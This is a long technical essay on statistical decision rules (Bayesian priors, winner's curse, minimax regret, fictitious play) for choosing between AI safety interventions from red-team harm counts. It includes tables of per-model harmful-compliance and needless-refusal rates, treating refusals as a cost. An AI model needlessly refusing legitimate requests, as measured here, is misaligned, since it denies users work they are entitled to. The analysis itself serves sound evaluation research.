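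The developer uses the record mainly to learn how much interventions differ. A Beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so the standard deviation of true harm rates is 4.8 percentage points under Beta(1, 19) and 6.6 points under Beta(0.5, 9.5). A and B tie at a standard deviation of 5.3 points. With a dozen past interventions, the developer's estimate of the standard deviation would have a typical error of at least a fifth, which is too imprecise to settle a choice this close. The developer also needs to include abandoned interventions in the record, because the deployed ones were selected partly for testing well.

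The evidence that learned priors help comes mostly from outside safety. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 167 online experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and compared estimates from the first run with the results of the repeat. The average error (in thousandths) was 1.280 for the raw results, 1.121 when every result was shrunk by a common factor learned from past experiments, and 1.012 with a hybrid method that shrinks extreme results less. The common factor had pulled the real successes too far toward the average. A developer would face the same problem with an intervention that really cuts harm tenfold, if most earlier ones had achieved little.

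The gain is less certain for AI benchmarks. *HSPR* (2026) uses a hierarchical posterior to estimate the benchmark scores of software agents. Removing the hierarchy raised the average error from 1.664 to 1.808 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.012 to 0.302, so the hierarchy may not have helped.

Harm rates may cluster by model family, which a hierarchical model could use. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that harmful compliance and needless refusal varied less within families than between them. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark stayed below 0.12%. But each family had few generations, and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance). A developer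 who pools results within a product line is making a plausible assumption that these data do not confirm.

Other researchers use past results to predict how a new model will answer individual questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) fits a Bayesian model to the results of earlier models and suggests its method could help safety teams that evaluate many candidates. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use such predictions to build an interval that narrows as testing continues, and find that it narrows more slowly when the predictions do not match the new model. A poorly matched prior does more damage in the Beta-binomial calculation because it moves the estimate itself.

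The developer also has to decide what the prior describes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own probability of a given behaviour, with an independent Beta prior. This suits the paper's aim of measuring how much a system's behaviour varies over repeated runs of the same prompt, but it would mislead a developer who ran each prompt once. If A's 200 attempts used 200 different prompts, each with its own Beta(1, 19) prior, the posterior mean of A's average harm rate would be 4.9%, barely different from the prior mean of 5%, because nothing learned from one prompt would carry over to the others. The developer can avoid this by putting a prior on the option's overall harm rate or by using a hierarchical prior that links the prompts.

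### Why the chosen option looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tests three variants with 200 attempts each, and all three have a true harm rate of 4%. The lowest of the three observed rates will average 2.9%. If the developer picks the variant with that rate, they are picking the luckiest one, and its observed rate will on average understate its true rate even though the testing was done correctly.

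This is the winner's curse, which Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in decision analysis (*The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006). It grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at about 0.85 standard errors for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty. The bias shrinks when the true values are far apart, because luck then has less influence on which option wins. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrected some figures in the 2006 paper, but this pattern remained.

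Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people tend to confuse. On the scale of harm rates, let q be the winner's observed rate, p_w its true rate and p* the true rate of the best option. Then

(p_w − q) − (p* − q) = p_w − p*

The first bracket is how much worse the deployed system will be than its test suggested. The second is the difference between the test result and what the best option would have delivered. The right-hand side is the regret, which depends on which option the developer chose and not on what they believed about it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, makes a similar point, that the optimizer may be choosing well and the error is in the forecast.

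In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the best observed result gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed. Cross-fitting usually gave the best prediction of how the winner would perform. This method involves choosing on one part of the data, evaluating on the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging. The uncorrected estimate was best only when the gap between treatments was large, at around 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes. Harm rates of 2% and 4% are only about 0.12 standard deviations apart, so a developer who quotes the winner's raw rate will usually be too optimistic. Corrections make the estimate noisier, however, so the developer may be unable to tell whether the winner beats the current system.

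If the prior is right, the posterior mean needs no correction for selection, because choosing an option using the same data that produced the posterior adds no new information about its harm rate. Mudd and colleagues prove this for options whose true effects come from the prior. Their simulations show that selection bias returns when the prior has the wrong mean or too few extreme values. It also returns when the developer selects on two measures, such as harm and refusals, but analyses only one. Testing a single change many times is a separate problem. A developer who red-teams one filter in five rounds and analyses only the rounds it passed needs an explicit correction, however good the prior.

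In the example with three variants, a Beta(1, 19) prior raises the winner's average estimate only from 2.9% to 3.1%, which removes about a sixth of the bias. The prior implies that interventions differ by several percentage points, so the posterior mean keeps most of the winner's apparent advantage even though the three variants are identical.

A fresh test of the chosen option gives an unbiased estimate without a prior, because the new attempts played no part in the choice. With 200 new attempts at a true rate of 4%, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The test corrects the forecast, but it does not undo a bad choice. If a poor result makes the developer switch to the runner-up, the runner-up needs its own fresh test, because the developer has selected again. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that needs neither a prior nor new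 data. It adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between candidates, so it would also cover options tested on the same prompts.

### Adding needless refusals to the loss

The posterior mean is the right summary only if the loss is proportional to the harm rate. The general Bayes rule works with any loss. For each option, the developer averages the loss over the posterior and deploys the option with the lowest average:

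expected loss of option d = ∫ L(d, p) × (posterior density of p) dp

A filter or a retrained model can also refuse legitimate requests. Suppose A refuses 6% of benign requests and B refuses 2%, and count the cost of one needless refusal as 1 and the cost of one harmful output as c. With equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, the expected loss is c times the posterior mean harm rate plus the refusal rate. Under Beta(1, 19), A's harm rate is lower by 0.227 points and its refusal rate is higher by 4 points, so A wins only if

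c > 4/0.227 ≈ 18

B is therefore the better choice unless a harmful output is worse than about 18 needless refusals. Many kinds of harmful output, such as detailed help with a weapon, clearly are, but a mildly offensive joke may not be.

The answer also depends on what share of requests are attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, there are 999 requests that could be needlessly refused for each one that could lead to harm, and the threshold rises to about 17,600 refusals per harmful output. The developer needs an estimate of how often real users attack the system, which a red-team sample cannot provide because it consists entirely of attacks.

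Developers also have to measure refusals, because they cannot infer them from harm rates. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between the two across 21 models. The table below shows the results for four of these models on one benchmark.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
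| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Qwen-2.5-7B does better than Llama-3-8B on both measures, so no value of c could justify choosing Llama. DeepSeek-R1-7B refuses slightly less often than Qwen but complies with far more harmful requests. With equal traffic, it would be the better choice only if a harmful output were less than a fiftieth as bad as a needless refusal. The harmful-compliance figures depend heavily on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, which agreed well on needless refusals but much less on harm.

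Some losses depend on more than the two rates. In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) study medical experiments using a loss that counts harming a patient twice as much as helping one. Their Bayes rule starts from a uniform prior over every way the patients might respond, then chooses whichever of treatment or no treatment has the higher posterior expected utility. They apply this loss to a 28-patient trial of vitamin C for sepsis, in which the treatment significantly reduced deaths. They calculated that the most likely explanation of the data was that the drug helped 21 people and endangered 7.

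An AI developer can put the same weight on new failures, and can observe them more directly than a doctor can. The developer can run the same prompt on both systems, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. Suppose a new variant fixes five of the current system's failures but fails on three prompts that the current system handled safely. Total failures fall by two, so a loss based on the harm rate favours the variant. If each new failure counts double, the three new failures outweigh the five repairs and the developer keeps the current system. Such a loss makes sense if customers have built products around the current system's behaviour. If outputs vary from run to run, the developer would have to repeat each prompt to know which failures are new.

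### Staying under a limit

A company may have promised to keep its harm rate below a limit, say 5%. The simplest loss is 1 if the true rate exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the limit, which is one minus the cumulative Beta distribution at 5%. Kher and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate how many prompts in a test set have a failure probability above some threshold.

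Under Beta(1, 19), B's posterior is Beta(1, 39), and the probability that its harm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^39, or 13.5%. A's posterior is Beta(5, 215), which gives 1.4%. These probabilities differ much more than the posterior means do, because B's twenty attempts leave substantial probability on high harm rates. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), which gives B the lower posterior mean, the probabilities are 8.3% for B and 1.2% for A. With this prior, a developer who cares about the average harm rate would deploy B, while one who cares about staying under the 5% limit would deploy A.

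However, this loss ignores all harm below the limit. S has a known rate of 4%, which is under the limit, so its expected loss is zero. The rule would therefore keep S over A, although A probably halves the harm. A better loss is the harm rate plus a penalty K for exceeding the limit. Under Beta(1, 19), A then beats S unless K is more than 125 percentage points of harm rate, and even a system whose every output is harmful has a harm rate of only 100 points. Only something outside the harm rate, such as a legal consequence, could make K that large. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), a K of about 7 points is enough to make A better than B.

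Drug regulators use a similar quantity. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes criteria that require a high posterior probability that a drug's effect exceeds a minimum worthwhile size. The equivalent rule for a filter would be to deploy it only if it has at least a 95% posterior probability of being under the limit. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, A passes at 98.6% and B fails at 86.5%.

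The average can also be low even if one prompt works every time, and an attacker who finds that prompt will use it repeatedly. Kher and colleagues show how to compute a posterior for the worst prompt in a set as well as for the average. In one of their case studies, they examine how often OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refuses 100 harmful prompts. If a developer expects attackers to share successful prompts, a loss based on the worst prompt may be more realistic than one based on the harm rate.

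### A threshold for deployment

Kaur uses the Bayes rule to decide how much evidence a safety test should supply before deployment. There are two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one, and two costs: C_FN for deploying an unsafe system and C_FP for delaying a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected cost when

P(elevated | data) × C_FN ≤ P(acceptable | data) × C_FP

Let L = C_FN/C_FP, the loss ratio. Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | data) × C_FN shows that the developer should deploy when the posterior odds of the elevated rate are at most 1/L. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio Λ, so the condition becomes

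Λ ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

This is where the target τ in Kaur's sample-size formula comes from. If an unsafe release is a hundred times as costly as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the developer then needs 915 clean attempts, plus about 138 more for each harmful output. If the developer instead gives the elevated rate a prior probability of one in ten, τ rises to 0.09 and 478 clean attempts are enough.

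The likelihood ratio for an elevated rate of 4% against an acceptable rate of 2% was 0.28 for A and 0.66 for B. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the developer should deploy A if the loss from an unsafe release is at most 3.6 times the loss from a needless delay, and B only if it is at most 1.5 times. At a loss ratio of 100, A would need about 730 attempts with the same 2% observed rate to justify deployment.

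These loss ratios depend on how the developer defines "unsafe". If unsafe means a harm rate above 5%, the Beta(1, 19) posterior supports deploying A at loss ratios up to 71 and B up to about 6. The two-rate version also assigns the same loss to every unsafe system, regardless of its harm rate. A developer with a full posterior can instead let the loss increase with the harm rate.

Under this formula, a developer with a loss ratio of 100 and prior odds below one in a hundred gets a threshold above 1 and may deploy without any testing. This is correct if the developer's confidence is justified, but developers tend to be confident in their own safety work. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which developers publish the threshold along with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it, so that outsiders can question both.

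### Answering the charge that priors are arbitrary

Two developers with the same data and the same loss can choose different options because they started with different priors. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced this objection in medicine. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a nonbinding draft. According to Becaris Publishing, the agency expects companies to fix their priors in the trial protocol, simulate how the design performs, check whether the data conflict with the prior, and repeat the analysis under other plausible priors. Fixing the prior in advance matters for safety tests too, because a team that favours B could otherwise see its clean result and then choose Beta(0.5, 9.5) as the prior to support it.

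Repeating the analysis under other priors is sensitivity analysis. For the posterior-mean rule, a little algebra covers every Beta prior at once. B has the lower posterior mean whenever

prior mean < 2.2% + 44%/(a + b)

A developer whose prior weighs as much as 20 attempts should choose B if the prior mean is below 4.4%, and one whose prior weighs as much as 10 should choose B if it is below 6.7%. The other losses behave differently under the same three priors:

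| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 19) | Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals a harmful output must outweigh for A to beat B | 1.9 | 18 | B always wins |
| Chance that A exceeds 5% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Chance that B exceeds 5% | 34% | 13.5% | 8.3% |

The choice between A and B depends greatly on which of these priors is right if refusals matter, but not at all if the limit is what matters.

Sensitivity analysis shows that the choice depends on the prior, but not which prior to use. The test results don't help much either, because the combined results for A and B are only 1.09 times as probable under Beta(1, 19) as under Beta(0.5, 9.5). A check for conflict between prior and data would therefore accept both priors. The developer also has to decide which priors are plausible enough to include in the analysis. Almost any choice will look fragile if the range of priors is wide enough, but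 a narrow range can hide a real disagreement.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing charitable projects, takes the objection further. It argues that Bayesian remedies for the winner's curse are often unrealistic and that not every kind of uncertainty should be forced into precise probabilities. This is a fair criticism of a prior for a new type of filter facing new attacks, because nobody has a record of comparable interventions. The criticism is stronger for an option like C, which has no tests of its own, and much weaker for the tenth training variant in a series, because the first nine are evidence about how much such variants differ.

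When the choice depends on the prior, collecting more data may be easier than arguing further about the prior. Under Beta(1, 19), five more attempts on B with no harmful output would put B ahead of A, while one harmful output among the five would raise B's estimate to 4.4%.

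## Choosing by minimax regret

The minimax-regret rule is the decision rule with the smallest maximum expected regret over all the harm rates considered possible. The developer can use it without specifying a prior.

The smallest case has two options and one attempt on each. Suppose the developer deploys the option whose single output was harmless, and tosses a coin if both outputs were harmful or both harmless. If the true harm rates differ by g, this rule picks the worse option with probability (1 − g)/2, so

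expected regret = g(1 − g)/2

The maximum expected regret is 12.5 percentage points, which occurs when the harm rates are 50 points apart. A developer who ignored the tests and tossed a coin could have an expected regret of 50 points, if one option always caused harm and the other never did. A developer who always deployed the first option could have a regret of 100 points.

### A game against an opponent

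Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, treats the problem as a game. The chooser picks a decision rule, and an imaginary opponent picks the harm rates, possibly at random, to maximize the chooser's regret. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest*, explain that a wider gap between the options increases the regret from a mistake but also makes the better option easier to identify. In the one-attempt case, a gap of g gives a mistake probability of (1 − g)/2, so the opponent maximizes expected regret, g(1 − g)/2, with a gap of 50 percentage points.

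An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. If E is the chooser's equilibrium rule, π is the opponent's equilibrium mixture of harm rates and D is any other rule, then

largest regret of D ≥ average regret of D under π ≥ average regret of E under π = largest regret of E

The first step holds because a maximum is never below an average. The second holds because E is the chooser's best reply to π. The last holds because π is the opponent's best reply to E, so it assigns probability only to harm rates at which E's regret is largest. So no rule has a smaller maximum regret than E.

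In the one-attempt case, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin to decide which option produces harmful outputs 25% of the time and which 75%. If the first option produces a harmful output and the second does not, the first is nine times as likely to be the 75% option as the 25% option, so the chooser should deploy the second. If both or neither produce a harmful output, each option is equally likely to be the 75% one, and a coin toss is as good as any other way of choosing.

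E is also the Bayes rule for the prior π, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. A developer who adopts minimax regret is in effect using π to choose a rule, even if nobody believes that prior.

### Equal numbers of tests

When every option has the same number of attempts, the minimax-regret rule is to deploy the option with the fewest harmful outputs and break ties at random. Schlag (2006), in *ELEVEN*, and Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, established this for two options. Chen and Guggenberger (2025), in *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples*, extended the result to any finite number of options. When each output is classed only as harmful or harmless, the extended result also follows from a theorem that Erich Lehmann published in 1966, building on work by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leo Goodman. Masten (2023),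 in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, reproduces the proof.

The first step shows that the developer loses nothing by considering only rules that treat the options alike. If a rule favours one option by name, the developer can shuffle the names at random before applying it. The shuffled rule's regret at any set of harm rates is the average of the original rule's regrets over all the ways of assigning those rates to the options, so its maximum regret is no higher than the original's.

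The second step finds the best of those rules. Suppose one option has harm rate p and the other a higher rate q, but the developer does not know which is which. After k₁ and k₂ harmful outputs in n attempts each, the probability of the data if the first option is the safer one, divided by the probability if the second is, equals

{ [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] }^(k₂ − k₁)

The ratio exceeds 1 whenever the first option had fewer harmful outputs, whatever p and q are. Deploying the option with the fewest harmful outputs is therefore the best even-handed rule at every pair of rates, so it has the smallest maximum regret. With more than two options, the proof makes the same comparison for each pair of options.

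The proof requires equal sample sizes, because otherwise shuffling the options' names would also shuffle the sample sizes. It also requires ties to be broken fairly. With one attempt on each option, always breaking ties in favour of the first option raises the maximum regret from 12.5 points to 25.

Stoye also gives a formula for the maximum regret. For two options with n attempts each, it is the largest value, over all a between ½ and 1, of

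(2a − 1) × P(at most n − 1 successes in 2n − 1 trials with success rate a)

The harm rates at the maximum are a and 1 − a, equally far from 50%. For large n, the formula gives about 0.12/√n.

| Attempts on each option | Harm rates at the maximum | Maximum regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% and 75% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 38% and 62% | 5.43 |
| 20 | 44% and 56% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 48% and 52% | 0.85 |
| 300 | 48.5% and 51.5% | 0.69 |

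The title of Schlag's paper refers to the eleven tests that are enough in total to keep maximum regret below 5 percentage points when there are two options. That limit is loose, however, because it exceeds S's entire harm rate of 4%.

The rule can handle graded harm as well as counts. Suppose a judge scores each output from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). Schlag's method randomly labels each output harmful or harmless based on its score, so an output scoring 0.3 has a 30% chance of being labeled harmful. It then applies the ordinary rule to the resulting counts, and the guarantee covers the average score. The random labeling adds noise and discards detail, so a developer might prefer to compare average scores directly, without the exact guarantee.

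### Computing a rule for unequal samples

Nobody has found a general formula for the minimax-regret rule when sample sizes are unequal, as they are here, with 200 attempts for A and 20 for B. Masten points out that numerical methods for solving games can approximate the rule, because it is an equilibrium strategy. One of the simplest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Two simulated players play the game repeatedly, each choosing the best response to the other's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in any game of this kind with finitely many strategies.

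1. The developer replaces the continuous range of harm rates with a grid, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. With two options, this gives 10,201 pairs of rates. A starting rule assigns a probability of deploying A to each of the 4,221 possible pairs of counts (0 to 200 for A, 0 to 20 for B). It could be 50% everywhere.
2. The opponent replies to the current rule. For every pair on the grid, the program multiplies the gap between the two rates by the probability that the rule picks the worse option. The opponent chooses the pair with the largest product.
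3. The chooser replies to the opponent. The program treats the list of all pairs the opponent has chosen so far as a prior, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. For each possible result, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior mean harm rate of each option, and the chooser deploys the lower one.
4. The program mixes this reply into the current rule. In round t the reply gets a weight of 1/(t + 1) and the old rule keeps the rest. The program then returns to the opponent's turn.

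In the one-attempt case, the starting rule is a coin toss, which has a maximum regret of 50 points. The opponent sets the first option's harm rate to 0% and the second's to 100%, and the chooser learns to deploy the first option when only the second causes harm. The opponent then swaps the rates, and the chooser learns to deploy the second option when only the first causes harm. The mixed rule's maximum regret is 50, 33 and 25 points after the first, second and third rounds, and it continues to fall toward 12.5. As the extreme rates produce less regret, the opponent moves to milder ones.

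The program also gives upper and lower limits on the lowest achievable maximum regret. The upper limit is the mixed rule's largest regret, and the lower limit is the average regret of the chooser's latest reply under the opponent's list. The developer can stop when the two are close enough.

The theorem for equal samples can be used to check the code, which should return a maximum regret of 0.0543 for five attempts per option and 0.0069 for 300, the 5.43 and 0.69 points in the table above. The grid must be fine enough to contain the opponent's best choice. With 300 attempts per option, a grid in steps of 5 points would leave out that choice, rates of 48.5% and 51.5%, and the program would return a maximum of about 0.55 points instead of 0.69. Any rule the program produces should therefore be checked on a finer grid.

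### How simple rules do when samples are unequal

Masten calculated the maximum regret of three simple rules for choosing between two options with unequal samples. The lowest-observed-rate rule deploys the option with the lower k/n. The Beta-prior rule gives an option with n attempts a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior, which has a mean of 50%, and deploys the option with the lower posterior mean. The third rule, which Stoye found to be optimal when a coin toss decides which option receives each test, subtracts each option's harmful outputs from its harmless ones and deploys the option with the higher difference.

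| Attempts on the two options | Lowest observed rate | Beta prior | Stoye's coin-toss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 and 5 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| 1 and 10 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 26.3 |
| 1 and 20 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 30.9 |
| 5 and 20 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 23.3 |
| 10 and 20 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 14.3 |

When one option has been tested only once, adding tests of the other makes the lowest-observed-rate rule worse. Its maximum regret rises from 12.5 points to 19.2 as the second option goes from one attempt to twenty. In the worst case at twenty attempts, the option tested once has a harm rate of 54% and the other has a rate of 8%. The poor option passes its only test 46% of the time, which gives it an observed rate of zero. The good option has probably failed at least once in twenty attempts, so the rule rejects it. When both options have only one attempt, the good option usually passes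 too, and a coin toss breaks the tie. More tests of the good option make a tie less likely, and the maximum regret approaches 25 points.

The lowest-observed-rate rule does badly only when the sample sizes are extremely unequal. With ten attempts on one option and twenty on the other, it is slightly better than the Beta-prior rule. Masten also proves that the lowest-observed-rate rule is approximately optimal for any number of options when the samples are large and of similar size.

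Stoye's coin-toss rule does badly here because it can favor an option merely for having been tested more. Masten discusses an example of Manski's in which one treatment succeeded 550 times in 1,000 and another 99 times in 100. The rule compares successes minus failures, so it chooses the first treatment, which scores 100 to the second's 98. In red-teaming, it would deploy a system with 450 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts over one with 1 in 100. The rule is optimal for someone who commits to it before coin tosses determine how many tests each option gets, and Masten attributes the odd result to using it after the sample sizes are known. For three or more options, Chen and Guggenberger found that the rule's natural extension may fail to be optimal even under coin-toss sampling.

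For A and B, the lowest-observed-rate rule picks B. The Beta-prior rule picks A, with posterior means of 5.2% for A and 9.1% for B. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of a harm rate, because the prior has a mean of 50% and counts as much as about 14 attempts for A and 4.5 for B. Masten finds that such rules often have a lower maximum regret than the alternatives, and suggests that the unknown optimal rule may resemble them.

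Another solution, proposed by Schlag, is to discard data at random until the samples are equal. The developer would keep 20 of A's 200 attempts, and the theorem would then guarantee a maximum regret of 2.7 points. About 65% of the time the 20 would contain no harmful output, leaving a tie with B. Overall, the developer would deploy B about two times in three, despite having started with ten times as much evidence about A.

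### The worst case is near 50%

With 200 attempts on each option, the maximum regret is 0.85 points, which occurs when the harm rates are 48% and 52%. The worst case is near 50% because a count varies most there, which makes a small gap hardest to detect. These rates are irrelevant to a developer whose system fails 1% of the time. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the whole gap between the options is 0.5 points, which is less than the guaranteed maximum regret.

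This objection weakens the guarantee more than it weakens the case for the rule. With equal samples, deploying the option with the fewest harmful outputs is provably the best even-handed rule at every pair of rates, including 1% and 0.5%, so a developer who would never meet a 50% harm rate should still use it. With unequal samples the objection is stronger, because the rates the opponent would choose affect which option the rule selects.

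The usual reply is to restrict the range of harm rates. Stoye notes that prior information can be used to limit the states considered possible, which raises no conceptual difficulty but may change the calculation. In fictitious play, the developer removes the excluded rates from the grid. For two options with 200 attempts each, a common ceiling on both harm rates has the following effect.

| Highest harm rate considered possible | Rates at the maximum | Maximum regret (points) |
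|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% and 52% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 7.9% and 10% | 0.48 |
| 5% | 3.6% and 5% | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.45% and 1% | 0.15 |

The rule stays the same in every row because the same ceiling applies to every option. With a 1% ceiling, choosing by coin toss could lead to a regret of half a percentage point, and making 200 attempts on each option removes about 70% of that.

Knowing the current system's harm rate has a similar effect without any ceiling. Economists call this case testing an innovation, and Stoye covers it too. If S is known to fail 4% of the time, the opponent controls only A's rate and has to keep it close to 4%, or the tests will expose the difference. With 200 attempts on A, the minimax-regret rule is to deploy A after seven or fewer harmful outputs, deploy it with a probability of about one in six after eight, and keep S after nine or more. The maximum regret is 0.24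 points, reached when A's true rate is about 3% or 5%. A had four harmful outputs, so the developer deploys it. The significance test, which requires three or fewer harmful outputs to deploy A, has a maximum regret of about 1.2 points.

### What a ceiling assumes

When samples are unequal, a ceiling can change the decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose A's rate is known to be 2% and B has been tested on 20 attempts. The opponent then chooses only B's rate. The minimax-regret rule is to keep A if B produced any harmful output, and otherwise to randomize between A and B.

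| Ceiling on B's harm rate | Probability of deploying B after 20 clean attempts | Maximum regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.74 |
| 4% | 69% | 0.61 |
| 3% | 79% | 0.43 |

Without a ceiling, the worst cases are a filter that never fails and one that fails 6.7% of the time. Deploying B after every clean result would raise the maximum regret to 1.17 points, and always deploying A would raise it to 2. Masten treats the probability as the share of people who receive each treatment, and a developer could likewise send 63% of traffic to B and 37% to A instead of choosing one at random. The expected regret is the same, and the developer would also learn how both perform.

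The 4% ceiling is reasonable because B filters the output of S. A filter can only block outputs, so under the same attacks B should not fail more often than S does. The 3% ceiling would need other evidence, such as a long record of similar filters, because the 20 clean attempts in B's own test are compatible with failure rates up to 13.9%. If the developer assumes 3% and B's true rate is 6.7%, the expected regret is 0.93 points, more than twice the maximum calculated under that assumption.

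A ceiling is a simplified prior that rules out some rates and assigns no relative probabilities to the rest. In all the restricted cases above, at least one of the opponent's worst choices lies exactly on the ceiling, so the guarantee depends heavily on the number that the developer has least reason to be precise about. Moving the ceiling on B from 4% to 3% cuts the maximum regret by almost a third without any new tests. A developer who thinks 3% is probably the limit would do better to express that belief as a prior than as a ceiling.

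Making no assumptions about how groups are related can also leave useful data unused. Stoye considers a planner who can treat different groups differently, and finds that analysing each group separately, using only its own data, achieves minimax regret. A developer using this approach to choose filters for a consumer chatbot and a coding tool would ignore the chatbot results when choosing for the coding tool, even if the two had given similar results for years. A hierarchical model would share that information, but only because its prior assumes the groups are related. The developer can also share information under minimax regret by assuming a limit on how far apart the two groups' harm rates are.

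Even when an option such as C has no tests, which is the extreme case of unequal sampling, the rule can give it some chance of deployment.

### The worst-case rule can ignore the data

The worst-case rule also avoids a prior, but it compares losses instead of regrets. If both options' harm rates are unknown, both could be 100%, in which case every rule does equally badly. Guggenberger and colleagues note that all rules are therefore optimal by this standard, including one that ignores the tests.

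If one option is well understood, the worst-case rule recommends it whatever the tests show. Keeping S guarantees a harm rate of 4%. Any rule that sometimes deploys A based on test results will occasionally do so when A's true rate is slightly above 4%, which makes the expected harm rate in that case higher than 4%. The worst-case rule therefore never deploys A, even after a million attempts on A with an observed harm rate of 0.1%. With that much data, a developer who deployed A whenever its observed rate was below 4% would have a maximum regret of about 0.003 percentage points. The worst-case rule gives up an improvement of 3.9 points to avoid that risk.

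Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, find the same behaviour in a broad class of problems where even unlimited data would only narrow the answer to a range, and where ignoring all the data is optimal by the worst-case standard. Stoye explains that the worst-case rule prepares for states in which outcomes are bad whether or not the decision affects them, while minimax regret prepares for states in which the decision matters a great deal. The worst-case rule may suit a developer who has promised never to make the system worse, but that developer has no use for a red-team budget.

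Minimax regret can also give a developer no reason to use the test data. Guggenberger and colleagues studied a decision maker who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the level that the worst 5% fall below, instead of the average. A developer who grades outputs by severity and worries mainly about the worst of them has this kind of goal. With a fixed number of tests on each of two options, every rule has the same maximum regret, the full width of the scale. If the current system's quantile is known, the best rule is to keep that system when its quantile lies in the better half of the scale and replace it when its quantile lies in the worse half, whatever the tests of the new option show.

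## Options that have not been tested

Option C combines training variant A with output filter B, and nobody has red-teamed it. If the developer only added the filter to A, C could not be more harmful than A under the same attacks, because a filter can only block outputs. But if the developer also retrained the model because the combination refused too many legitimate requests, the retraining may have undone some of what made A safer. C could then be the safest of the four options or the most dangerous.

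### The Bayes and worst-case rules without data

A developer who uses the lowest-observed-rate rule has to leave C out, which amounts to assuming that C is worse than everything tested.

The Bayes rule applies to C unchanged. C has no test counts, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and the developer compares C's prior mean with A's posterior mean. Under a Beta(1, 19) prior for every option, C's mean is 5% and A's is 2.27%, so the developer deploys A. The developer would deploy C if C's prior mean were below 2.27%.

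When loss is proportional to the harm rate, the spread of the prior does not affect the choice. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 45 chance that C fails on every attempt, and that otherwise it never fails. C's prior mean is then 2.2%, and the rule favours it over an option that has been tested 200 times. A developer who finds that choice reckless cares about more than the average harm rate and should use a different loss. Someone who wants to keep the harm rate under 5%, for example, could compare the probabilities of exceeding that limit, which are 38% for C under the Beta(1, 19) prior and 1.4% for A.

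Under the Bayes rule, the developer never needs to randomise. Deploying C with a probability of 20% and A otherwise has an expected loss that is a weighted average of the two options' expected losses, which cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Manski finds that a Bayesian planner's best policy is almost always a single treatment when the objective is linear, but may be a mixture when it is not. According to *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024), randomising can also be optimal for someone who uses a set of priors because no single one seems right. For that person, the best plan before seeing the data may differ from the best choice afterwards.

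Under the worst-case rule, the developer rejects C, because an untested option might fail on every attempt. An upper bound on C's harm rate helps only if it is below the highest rate that A could have. If A's rate is known to be 2%, the developer deploys C only when C's rate cannot exceed 2%, which means C is certain to be no more harmful than A. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that favor the existing policy in this way may never learn the merits of the alternatives.

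### One tested option and one untested option

If neither option has been tested, a developer can only deploy the first with some fixed probability a and the second with probability 1 − a. The regret is a if the first option always causes harm and the second never does, and 1 − a if the reverse is true. The larger of the two is smallest when a is one half, so a developer who follows minimax regret chooses by coin toss, with a maximum regret of 50 percentage points.

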